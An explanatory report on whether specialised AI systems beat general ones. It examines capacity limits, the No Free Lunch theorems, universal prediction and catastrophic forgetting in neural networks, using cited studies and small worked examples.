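# Do specialised AI systems always outperform general ones? Capacity trade-offs when one network learns several tasks

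## What does it mean to say that a specialised system beats a general one?

In this report, a *specialist* is an artificial intelligence system trained or built for one task or one narrow family of tasks. Chess engines are specialists, and so is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A *generalist* is a single system trained for many different tasks. The language models behind today's chatbots are generalists, since they can translate, write code, summarise contracts and answer questions about proteins. People commonly expect a specialist to beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. If they are right, AI should develop into a large collection of narrow tools. Otherwise, a few broad systems may handle most tasks.

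Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "specialized systems often outperform general ones", or that it is often easier to make two systems for two tasks than one system that does both well (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, 9 July 2020). These claims differ, because a system can be easier to make without performing better. Garfinkel's example was that researchers found it easier to build a good player of one Atari game than a good player of all of them. He compared this to cells specialising in larger organisms and workers specialising in more complex economies. He has also named considerations that favour generality. He noted in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode* that the interview was recorded about a year before its release,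 so the Atari example describes the field in roughly 2019.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is highly unlikely to outperform a protein specialist at proteins or a laundry specialist at laundry. They reason that resources are finite, so whatever a system uses for unrelated tasks is unavailable for the one that matters, and that tasks sharing a network can interfere with each other. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, a result about performance averaged over all possible problems, and the success of AlphaFold. AlphaFold shows that concentrated effort can succeed, but they cite no generalist that had the same protein data and resources, so it is hard to tell how much breadth would have reduced its performance.

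Their wording also shifts. Earlier they expect that the generalist will not *match* the specialist, which rules out a tie, but in the closing discussion they say that it will probably not *exceed* the specialist, which allows one. The earlier passage also makes an exception for a generalist that "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each kind of input to its own sub-network, and says that it may keep up. This exception weakens their claim considerably, because such a system still does many tasks and is therefore still a generalist.

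Saying that a specialised system beats a general one can also mean that it costs less, even if it performs no better. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a processor for running language models, argues that on narrow, repetitive jobs a small model trained for the job can match a far larger general one at a fraction of the cost. It cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues (2025) that the small model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than a general model 10 to 25 times its size. *Exstill* has hardware to promote, but the claim is reasonable.

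### How a network learns

A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. Numbers that represent the input, such as the pixels of a picture or fragments of text called tokens, pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step. The last layer gives the output. A network's size is its number of parameters.

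Training sets the weights. It needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. *Gradient descent* then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

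θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the size of the step. A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. Each step is calculated only from the current examples, and nothing in the rule prevents it from making the network worse on others. To check whether the network has learned more than its training examples, researchers measure the *validation loss*, which is the loss on examples they held back from training.

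A *task* is a kind of input together with a loss for judging the outputs, such as translating English into French. A network can learn two tasks, A and B, jointly or sequentially. In *joint training*, the network learns from a mix of examples from both tasks and lowers a combined loss, such as ½(L_A + L_B). In *sequential training*, the network first lowers L_A, then starts from the resulting weights and lowers L_B without A's examples. *Fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model on a narrower set of data, is usually sequential in form, though the person doing it may care only about the second task.

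*Capacity* is roughly how much a network can hold. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters. It can pass through any two points with different x, but usually not through three. Networks with millions or billions of parameters also have a limit, though it is far less clear-cut.

### What to hold equal

Suppose, then, that a specialist makes fewer errors than a generalist. One may still ask whether the generalist was smaller, had seen fewer examples, or cost a tenth as much to run. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, showed how much turns on such questions. They compared three kinds of transformer, the design behind most language models, and the ranking reversed with the measure of cost. The Universal Transformer uses the same weights again at each layer, so it looks good per parameter and poor per arithmetic operation. The Switch Transformer is a *mixture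 of experts*, a network that sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks; it looks poor per parameter and good per operation. Dehghani and colleagues were comparing designs, not breadth of training, but the difficulty carries over directly. At least five comparisons are in use:

1. Same number of parameters.
2. Same task data: both systems learn from the same examples of the task in question, whatever else the generalist has seen.
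3. Same training compute, meaning the same amount of arithmetic during training.
4. Same cost per answer once the system is running.
5. Best system available, whatever its cost.

An invented example shows how the winner can change. An insurer wants to send each incoming letter to the right department and has 50,000 letters that its clerks have already sorted. All the systems below learn from those letters, and the generalists also learn 49 other office tasks.

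| System | Parameters | Hours of training | Cents per 1,000 letters | Misrouted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small specialist | 100 million | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Small generalist | 100 million | 50 | 1 | 80 |
| Mixture-of-experts generalist | 1 billion, of which 100 million per letter | 50 | 1 | 55 |
| Large generalist | 10 billion | 5,000 | 100 | 35 |
| Large generalist, fine-tuned on the letters | 10 billion | 5,001 | 100 | 25 |

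At 100 million parameters, the specialist beats the generalist, with 60 errors to 80. If only the letters are held equal, the large generalist beats the small specialist, with 35 errors to 60. When training compute is held equal, the result depends on whether the comparison covers one task or all fifty. Given an hour each, the specialist wins easily on letters, because a generalist covering fifty tasks would have spent little more than a minute on them. But an insurer that needs all fifty tasks would have to train fifty small specialists. That would take fifty hours, the same as the mixture of experts, which misroutes fewer letters. The mixture also wins on a budget of one cent per thousand letters, because it stores a billion weights but uses only a tenth of them at a time. With unlimited resources, the fine-tuned system is best. Whether that counts as a win for specialists is partly a matter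 of definition, since the system is classed as a specialist here because it does one job, but nearly all of its training was general.

Real studies show the same dependence. One of them compares networks of equal size on Garfinkel's own example. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained transformers to predict what happens next in Atari games, using 100,000 recorded steps per game, or about two hours of play. Some networks learned a single game and others learned all 26. At the same width and depth, the single-game network had the lower validation loss in each of the four games that Kim displays. This loss measures prediction error, not game score. Size is matched only between individual networks, so the 26 single-game networks together have 26 times as many parameters as the one that covers every game.

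Kim also found that in six of the 26 games, enlarging the single-game network made it perform worse, because it fitted the small stock of recorded play too closely. Learning several games at once reduced performance at a given network size. But once the joint network was large enough to fit its training data, enlarging it up to about 1.2 billion parameters never made it worse.

Giving both networks the same task data can reverse the result, even when they are also the same size. Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?*, trained networks of 126 million parameters for nine kinds of text, from legal documents to film subtitles. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token; a perplexity of 18 means roughly that the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 18 equally likely tokens. A network trained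 only on a million tokens of text from the target domain reached 227.1, while one trained first on general web text and then fine-tuned on the same million tokens reached 18.2. With 64 million tokens of domain text, the domain-only network reached 17.6 and the fine-tuned one 12.0. The web-trained network scored 33.0 before any fine-tuning, which was better than the domain-only network trained on one million tokens but worse than the one trained on 64 million.

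When two models are matched only on training data, a difference in size can outweigh every other difference. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a general scientific model of about a trillion parameters with Biology-Instruction, a much smaller biology specialist trained on the same underlying data. On a protein-fluorescence task, the general model scored 78.14 and the specialist scored 2.57. The general model had also received the data in more fluent wording, and we cannot tell from this pair how much of the gap is due to breadth and how much to size.

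Giving specialised and general models equal compute brings its own imbalance, in the amount of distinct text each is trained on. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) compares specialised and general versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, at four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Both versions continued training from the existing model with the same compute. Because the specialised text was a small filtered part of the general collection, the specialised models went through theirs seven times and the general models only once. It is not obvious that one could avoid this imbalance.

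On running costs specialists do well, with a catch. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) reports that a vision model trained for one particular site can outperform general models that cost four times as much to run, but each new site needs its own training. Grangier and colleagues wrote the trade-off as an equation for the cost of serving N domains:

C_total(N) = C_generic + N × C_specialisation

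Grangier and colleagues trained their best small specialist on web text resampled to resemble the target domain, then fine-tuned it on text from the domain itself. With a million tokens of domain text, it at least matched a general model six times its size that was fine-tuned on the same text, and it took about a quarter of the computation to run. The specialist needed up to 130 hours of processor time separately for each domain, while the larger model needed up to 650 hours once, plus a few minutes per domain. On those figures, total training time is about equal at five domains, and the general model needs less beyond that. Grangier and colleagues measured only perplexity, but *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling* (2024) found that the same resampling method also produces strong models for answering questions.

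Whether a specialised system is the better choice also depends on how much it will be used. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the company DatologyAI mixed domain text into the general training of a one-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it. It compared the result with a fine-tuned model three times as large whose earlier training had included no domain text. The smaller model did better on mathematical proofs and worse on music and chemistry. Training it costs more than fine-tuning a large model that already exists, and DatologyAI puts the break-even point at around a trillion tokens of use, which a small firm may never reach.

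### "Always", "usually" and "at equal size"

Specialised systems do not always beat general ones. The web-trained network, for example, beat a specialist of the same size trained from scratch. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also proves that a generalist that reaches the lowest possible loss on an even mixture of tasks reaches it on each task separately, so no specialist can do better. This condition is demanding, and a network with too little capacity may be unable to meet it.

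The claim that specialised systems "usually" win depends on which tasks and systems are counted and when, so a tally from 2019 is weak evidence about 2026. The claim that they win "at equal size" is the most defensible of the three, and Kim's results support it. It is also the furthest from the choice a buyer faces, because the generalist on offer is typically much larger.

The popular argument for the equal-size claim is that a network trained on a second task gets worse at the first, but this argument does not separate two possible causes. *Overwriting* occurs when a network gets worse at an earlier task because later training, without examples of that task, changed the weights the task depended on. *Competition for room* occurs when performance drops because the tasks together need more capacity than the network has, even if it trains on them at the same time.

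A straight line, y = ax + b, can fail to fit a set of points because of how it was trained or because it lacks the capacity. Suppose a and b start at 0, so that the line passes through (0, 0), and we then train it only on (1, 1). Gradient descent raises a and b equally until each is ½, and the line now misses (0, 0) by ½. The line has the capacity to fit both points, since y = x passes through them. If three points do not lie on a line, no order or mixture of training will make it fit all three.

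Sodhani, Chandar and Bengio (2018), in *Towards Training Recurrent Neural Networks for Lifelong Learning*, draw the same distinction under the names catastrophic forgetting and capacity saturation. They report that a network that runs out of capacity is more likely to forget, but that a very large one forgets too. A network that resists forgetting can also fill up sooner, because it keeps more of what it learned. Other writers separate the two problems less clearly. *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2018), a review, recommends extra neural resources as a strong remedy for forgetting. That works in designs such as progressive networks, which freeze the old weights to protect earlier tasks and add a new block of weights for every task so that the network can go on learning.

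## Does any theorem guarantee that specialists win?

The No Free Lunch theorems are the results most often cited in favour of specialists. David Wolpert published the best-known version for learning from examples in 1996. A year later, he and William Macready published a counterpart for search, where a program tries inputs to a function to find one with a high or low value. Under both theorems, all methods perform equally well on average if the average covers every possible problem and gives each the same weight.

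*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. In a version with slightly different numbers from the paper's, someone has tried five kinds and disliked them all. The remaining three could turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. A sensible learner predicts that all three will be bad too, while a contrarian predicts that all three will be tasty.

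| The three untried kinds | Errors of the sensible learner | Errors of the contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| bad, bad, bad | 0 | 3 |
| bad, bad, tasty | 1 | 2 |
| bad, tasty, bad | 1 | 2 |
| tasty, bad, bad | 1 | 2 |
| bad, tasty, tasty | 2 | 1 |
| tasty, bad, tasty | 2 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty, bad | 2 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty, tasty | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other set of predictions gives the same counts: no errors in one case, one error in three cases, two errors in three cases and three errors in one case. Tossing a coin gives the same number of errors on average.

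The tie comes from treating the eight cases as equally likely. This assumes that the five bad bowls are no guide to the other three, which, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The assumption also doesn't help defenders of specialists, because under it an oatmeal specialist would average 1.5 errors like everyone else.

Wolpert does not claim that the world is like this. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weighting as a tool for proving other results. The more useful result is a formula for how well a method performs on the problems it actually meets:

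expected performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on f)

The sum runs over all possible problems f, and P(f) is the probability of meeting each one. A method does well if it is good at the problems that are likely to come up. If it beats random guessing on some problems, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest, but those may be problems that nobody ever meets. Both generalists and specialists can be good at the likely problems.

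A weaker theorem does not need equal weighting. For every learner that turns data into predictions by a fixed rule, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this version, which rules out a universal learner. In the simplest proof, the learner that does well gives the right answers whatever data it receives, like the contrarian in the last case of the table. Building such a specialist on purpose would require knowing the answers already, so this proof does not show how to build a specialist that beats a given generalist. The theorem also applies to the specialist, which must do badly in some situations too.

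### Finite energy and infinitely many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues use No Free Lunch to argue against definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that cover anything a computer could do. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each, so a system that concentrates on a finite set should outperform it. If energy E is split equally among N tasks, each task gets E/N, which approaches zero as N grows.

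Dividing the budget unequally does not help much, because 100 units can give a full unit to at most 100 tasks. So the argument works if every task needs separate effort. It differs from the No Free Lunch theorem, which holds even for a learner with unlimited energy.

The argument wrongly assumes that each task takes separate effort. Adding 2 and 3 is one task, adding 17 and 58 is another, and there are infinitely many more. A pupil who learns the method for addition can do them all after a finite amount of study. The effort per task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows, yet the pupil still gets the answers right.

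The limit also has little bearing on systems that anyone might build. With two tasks, such as protein folding and laundry folding, an equal split leaves half the energy for each, which may or may not be enough. Whether the second task takes anything from the first depends on whether capacity is short and whether the two are unrelated. No Free Lunch doesn't settle either question, and it gives no ranking for any particular pair of tasks.

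Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, based on planning. Some planning problems are intractable in the worst case, and a specialist can avoid the worst cases by accepting only a restricted range of situations. This gives it a real advantage over a system that treats every situation as though it might be the worst. However, a generalist that recognises an easy case can use the same shortcut, and the specialist has no advantage on the hard cases.

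### Real problems are simpler than random ones

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose an alternative to equal weighting based on compression. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million digits of 010101…, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Most strings are like the random digits, and at most one in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Weighting all possible problems equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on noise.

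Labels in real data, by contrast, usually follow patterns. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of picture collections and of tables from many fields, and most took far less space than random labels would. To test whether networks also favour simple patterns, they took a convolutional network, which is designed to find local patterns in pictures, and trained it on tables about subjects such as flight delays and clicks, turning each column into a pixel. The network learned to classify the rows well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. A mathematical guarantee on its error, based only on how far the trained network could be compressed, came close to the error they measured.

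Language models also have this bias towards simplicity. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences as the formulas behind them grew longer. Its larger versions had a stronger bias towards simple sequences, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced simple sequences far more often than chance would, so some of the bias must come from the design of the network.

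Wolpert points out that showing real problems are not equally likely does not by itself favour any method, since the more likely problems might suit some other method better. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also need to show that networks favour the kinds of patterns found in real data, and their experiments support this. The experiments undermine the claim that every kind of problem needs its own kind of learner, but they do not prove that a general learner is as good as a specialised one, because a method designed for tables might still beat the picture network on tables.

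Goldblum and colleagues also show that a learner can choose among methods by itself. If it tests 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-back examples and picks the best, that model's error on new data will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. They combined a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a large one, which did better on big datasets, and penalised reliance on the large one. The combination did well on both kinds of dataset.

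### A generalist that stays close to every specialist

The theory of combining predictors is much older and gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose a generalist combines 1,024 specialists that each predict the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s. It starts by giving each specialist a weight of 1/1,024 and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. After every symbol, it raises the weights of the specialists that gave that symbol a high probability and lowers the others.

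The loss for each symbol is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that the generalist's total loss can exceed that of specialist i by only a fixed amount:

L_generalist − L_i ≤ −log₂ w_i

Here w_i is specialist i's starting weight, which is 1/1,024 for each of the 1,024 specialists. The generalist's probability for the whole string is the weighted sum of the specialists' probabilities, so it is at least 1/1,024 of what any one of them gave. The generalist's total loss is therefore at most 10 bits more than the best specialist's, however long the string. Over a million symbols, that is at most 0.00001 bits per symbol. However, the generalist has to run all 1,024 specialists.

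In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over all computable probability distributions. This mixture stays within a constant number of bits of any specialist that a person could program. The constant can be large because infinitely many predictors share a total weight of 1. A specialist with a starting weight of 2^−1,000,000 could finish a million bits ahead of the mixture. So a specialist with a lot of built-in knowledge may keep its lead for a long time.

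A worse problem is that nobody can program this generalist. If somebody could, a second program could work out, at each step, which symbol the generalist assigns the lower probability, and output that one. The generalist would lose at least one bit on every symbol, while a specialist containing the second program would predict the string perfectly, which contradicts the guarantee. Sterkenburg traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and shows that it still holds under later, looser definitions of "computable".

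*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a more favourable assessment, on the ground that computable processes include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Even if so, the ideal predictor cannot be computed. Sterkenburg also doubts that it teaches much about machine learning, since its guarantee comes from including every specialist in the mixture, not from a preference for simplicity.

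Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) examines general predictors that a computer can run. It measures the complexity of both strings and predictors by the length of their shortest program. A predictor that can eventually learn every endless string of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of n bits, give or take a constant, so powerful predictors have to be complex. This follows from Putnam's trick, because for any simple predictor, a program only slightly longer can generate a string that the predictor never learns to predict.

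Legg also proved that a general predictor needs little more than n bits. For n = 100, a predictor of about 115 bits plus a constant can learn every infinite string that a program of up to 100 bits generates, and there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs that short. Some single strings of roughly that complexity already need a predictor nearly as large. A predictor for the whole collection therefore only has to be slightly longer than one for its hardest string, which is a long way from E/N. However, Legg's predictor takes longer to run because it runs all those programs side by side, and he allowed it unlimited data.

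### General or universal?

A public dispute in December 2025 concerned the same gap between what a system could learn in principle and what it can do with limited resources. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta and is one of Goldfeder's co-authors, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that humans only seem general to themselves, and cited chess, which computers play far better than people do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025).

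Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the problems it learns from. But he argued that, with enough time, memory and data, the architecture of a general system could learn anything computable. He described human brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. He found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess. Elon Musk sided with him, saying "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* (2025).

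Goldfeder and colleagues replied in a 2026 paper that humans are neither general nor universal. They wrote that even if the brain resembles a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, and it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides can be right, because Hassabis is describing what a system could learn without limits, while LeCun's side is describing what it can do within them. Neither description determines whether a specialist or a generalist wins at a given task. Chess engines do beat humans, who are generalists, but an engine and a human brain differ in almost everything besides breadth, so this is hardly a matched comparison.

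### A specialist could copy the generalist's weights

One argument for specialists does hold, and it needs no assumption about which problems are likely. Take a generalist and a specialist with the same architecture and the same number of parameters. Any weights that the generalist can have, the specialist can have too. If θ_G stands for the generalist's weights and θ_A for the best possible weights for task A, then

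L_A(θ_A) ≤ L_A(θ_G)

where L_A is the average loss over everything the task will present, not only the training examples. If the generalist misroutes 80 letters in a thousand, then the specialist's network has at least one setting that misroutes 80 or fewer. At equal size, the best possible specialist never loses.

A specialist may only tie with a generalist. If one straight line fits two points exactly, a line fitted to just one of them can't fit that point any better. Specialising helps only when no single line fits all the points.

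The argument is about the best weights that exist, but a real specialist has the weights its training found, which can be much worse. Grangier and colleagues trained one network only on a million tokens of the target text, and it performed far worse than a web-trained network of the same size. The specialist would have matched the other network if it had the same weights, but its training did not find them because a million tokens are too few to identify weights that also work on new text. This shortage of data is one of the main reasons to train on other tasks as well.

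Copying a generalist also requires someone to train it first. The resulting "specialist" would be a generalist used for one job, so its success would be only weak evidence that specialisation helps.

A generalist can match the specialists if it is large enough to contain them all. Fifty specialists of 100 million parameters each have five billion parameters in total. A generalist with slightly more than five billion could store all fifty and use the extra parameters to identify the task. For sizes in between, neither argument shows which does better. The result depends on how much the fifty tasks have in common and on which weights training finds.

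## Why does a network get worse at one task when it is then trained on another?

A network's final weights depend heavily on the order in which it is trained on its tasks. When a network trains on task A and then on task B alone, its performance on A often collapses. Researchers call this *catastrophic interference* or *catastrophic forgetting*. In several of the best-known experiments, it happened even though the network had enough capacity to learn both tasks.

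A network trained on task A and then on task B can get worse at A because both skills depend on the same weights. Gradient descent on B adjusts the weights only to reduce B's loss, so it will change a weight even if A depends on it. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* points out that this can happen in any learning algorithm that updates shared weights from the current examples without using past ones. Fine-tuning a large language model also fits that description.

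### A unit with two weights

The smallest example needs a single unit with two inputs and two weights:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. Task A has one example, in which the input (1, 1) should give 1. The output for this input is w₁ + w₂, so any two weights that add up to 1 solve the task. Both inputs are 1, so gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops when each is 0.5.

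Task B also has one example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 0. The network's output for this input is w₁, which is now 0.5, so training lowers w₁ to 0. The second input is 0, so w₂ has no effect on B's loss and stays at 0.5. The weights end at (0, 0.5), and the output for task A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

Only the weights (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1) would have solved both tasks. Joint training finds them because A's loss keeps pushing both weights up while B's loss pushes w₁ back down, until both losses reach zero.

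| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After training on B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After A again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| After B again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Joint training instead | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So the unit forgot half of task A, although two weights were enough for both tasks. To get from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), w₂ has to rise while w₁ falls, and only A's example can raise w₂. Alternating between the tasks also works, but slowly, as each round halves the remaining error on A.

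Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out the general theory for models of this kind, with any number of weights and tasks. They assume that each task has many solutions and that at least one set of weights solves every task, so a lack of capacity can't explain the forgetting. On a chart with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other, the solutions to A form one line and the solutions to B form another, and the lines cross at (0, 1). Training on a task moves the weights to the nearest point on that task's line, which usually isn't where the lines cross.

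How much the model forgets depends on the angle between the tasks' inputs. Training on task B after task A changes the weights only in the direction of B's input. If that direction is at right angles to A's input, the output for A stays the same. If the two directions coincide, the weights that solve A already solve B, so they don't need to change. After one pass through the two tasks, forgetting is worst when the angle is 45 degrees, as it is between (1, 1) and (1, 0).

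Very similar tasks do little harm at first, but repeated training is slow to repair it. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible error, the formula of Evron and colleagues gives a worst-case average error after one pass of 0.125 at 45 degrees and 0.015 at 10 degrees. After five passes, the error falls to 0.0005 at 45 degrees but only to 0.011 at 10 degrees.

With enough tasks, the damage can be almost total. Evron and colleagues constructed long sequences in which each task resembles the one before. After a single pass, the model's average error on the tasks it had learned can be arbitrarily close to 1, even though a single solution would fit them all. If the tasks instead keep coming back in random order, the expected error falls towards zero at least as fast as one over the number of training rounds. Their example is a pedestrian detector that a carmaker trains in one country at a time.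 Whether it still works in the first country depends partly on the order in which the countries are visited.

### Addition sums and word lists

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to wide attention in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews their results and the decade of research that followed. McCloskey and Cohen first taught a small network the 17 sums that contain a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it got them all right, they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. At first, the network got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

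McCloskey and Cohen's other experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory by the psychologists Barnes and Underwood. People in that study learned pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as *dax* and *regal*, and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old adjectives gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the same kind of lists, with an extra input to mark which list each question came from, because the lists would otherwise have contradicted each other and no network of any size could have answered correctly. Even with the marker, the network lost almost the entire first list when it learned the second.

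The same network easily learned both lists when it trained on them together, so it had room for both. McCloskey and Cohen also tried changing the step size and the number of units in the hidden layer (between input and output), practising the first list for longer and freezing some of the weights, but none of this reduced the forgetting satisfactorily.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found much the same in *encoder* networks, which learn to reproduce their input as their output. He trained the networks on items in sequence, then tested whether they recognised the items. They rapidly forgot items that they had learned well. The larger networks retained items better when he trained them on groups of items rather than single items, but the losses were still heavy, and adding hidden units didn't help.

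Ratcliff also found that more learning could make the networks worse at telling studied items from new ones. An encoder that has learned enough patterns may copy any input correctly, even inputs it wasn't trained on, so an accurate copy no longer shows that an item was studied. In that case the network hasn't lost the old items, but a recognition test alone might suggest that it has.

How much a network seems to forget also depends on the measure. In the early studies, an item counted as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured relearning time instead, and found that a network that had apparently lost everything could often recover it after very little training, so the weights must have kept much of the old knowledge. French notes that later work found cases where earlier training did not speed up relearning. The two-weight unit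 keeps some of what it learned, because its error on A is 0.5 after training on B, compared with 1 before any training.

### Why sharing weights is useful anyway

Training a network on one example also changes its answers to similar ones. This often lets it answer questions it wasn't trained on, but it causes errors when a similar question needs a different answer. A lookup table doesn't suffer from this catastrophic forgetting, because it stores each sum in its own row and adding a row leaves the others unchanged. For the same reason, a table that contains 3 + 4 and 3 + 6 but not 3 + 5 can't answer 3 + 5.

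French describes this as an example of the *stability–plasticity problem*, which is how to make a system respond to new input without radically disrupting what it has already learned. He regards the single set of shared weights as the root cause of both the network's ability to generalise and its forgetting. His 1991 remedy, *activation sharpening*, made the most active hidden units slightly more active and the rest less active. Each item then relied on fewer units, and items overlapped less. The network forgot much less, provided it did not have to learn too many patterns. However, networks with such sparse activity tend to generalise less well to new examples.

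The conflict is milder in fields with strong regularities. McRae and Hetherington showed in 1993 that if a network first trains on a random sample from such a field, it does not suffer catastrophic interference when it later learns more from that field. Once it has learned the regularities, a new item looks much like the old ones and requires only small changes to the network.

French also suggests that the forgetting is so severe because the error surface is full of "weight cliffs", places where a small change to the weights has a drastic effect, and that forgetting would not be a problem on a smooth and predictable surface. His evidence is an experiment by Kolen and Pollack, who varied the starting weights of a tiny network and found that its learning time changed erratically. But the experiment didn't measure forgetting, and Evron and colleagues later showed that models with perfectly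 smooth error surfaces can forget nearly everything. Severe forgetting can therefore happen without cliffs, though they may make it worse in deep networks.

### Mixing the old examples back in

These results suggest a simple way to test why a network that learned task A and then task B got worse at A. Researchers can keep the network the same size, mix A's examples back into the training, and check whether it now does both tasks about as well as it did each one alone. If it does, the cause was overwriting. If it still fails after plenty of training, it may not have enough capacity for both tasks.

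The two-weight unit fails the test once it has a third task. Suppose that task C requires the input (0, 1) to give 0. Task B requires w₁ = 0, task C requires w₂ = 0, and task A requires the weights to add up to 1, so no pair of weights can satisfy all three. Joint training settles on (⅓, ⅓), with an error of ⅓ on each task. Changing the order of training or protecting old weights cannot reduce all three errors at once.

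A failure in a real network is harder to interpret. The training may have been too short or the step size wrong, or the tasks may have pushed the weights in opposite directions at every step. Training a larger network on the same mixture of tasks can help identify the cause. If the larger network succeeds, the smaller one probably lacked the capacity to learn all the tasks.

Enlarging the network without mixing in the old examples tells us much less. If the bigger network forgets less, that does not prove the smaller one was full, because extra size can also reduce overwriting. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) studied a linear model that learns two tasks in sequence and has more weights than either task has examples. Adding weights reduced forgetting, even though the model could already fit its data exactly. A likely reason is that in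 a large model the changes for B are nearly at right angles to whatever A needs. The squared cosine of the angle between two random directions averages ½ in two dimensions, but 1/1,000 in a thousand. *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024) returned to Barnes and Underwood's task and found that systems with much more capacity than they needed could learn new word pairs and still remember the old ones. Ratcliff's extra hidden units, however, made no difference.

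French reports rat experiments that resemble the joint-training test. Some rats learned that pressing a lever brought food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had taken to switch to 8, as though nothing remained of the original lesson. Other rats learned both delays in the same period and could later switch quickly between them, even after a long spell with only one. The comparison with networks is loose because nobody observed the connections in the rats' brains, but evidently a rat has the capacity to retain both delays.

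### Replay of old examples

If mixing in the old examples prevents forgetting, one remedy is to keep some of them, a method called *replay* or *rehearsal*. While the network trains on B, each batch also contains a few examples from A, so A's loss contributes to every step. In the two-weight unit, A's examples push w₂ up. French found that every scheme for choosing which old examples to replay had made forgetting less severe.

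In 1995 Anthony Robins published a version of replay for cases where the old examples are gone. Before training the network on the new task, he fed it random inputs and recorded its outputs. He called these input-output pairs *pseudopatterns* and mixed them with the new examples, as a rough record of what the network could already do. This works less well than replaying real examples, partly because pseudopatterns can also preserve outputs that the old task doesn't need. For example, after training on A, the two-weight unit gives 0.5 for the random input (0, 1). A pseudopattern with that answer would hold w₂ at 0.5, but the joint solution requires w₂ to rise to 1.

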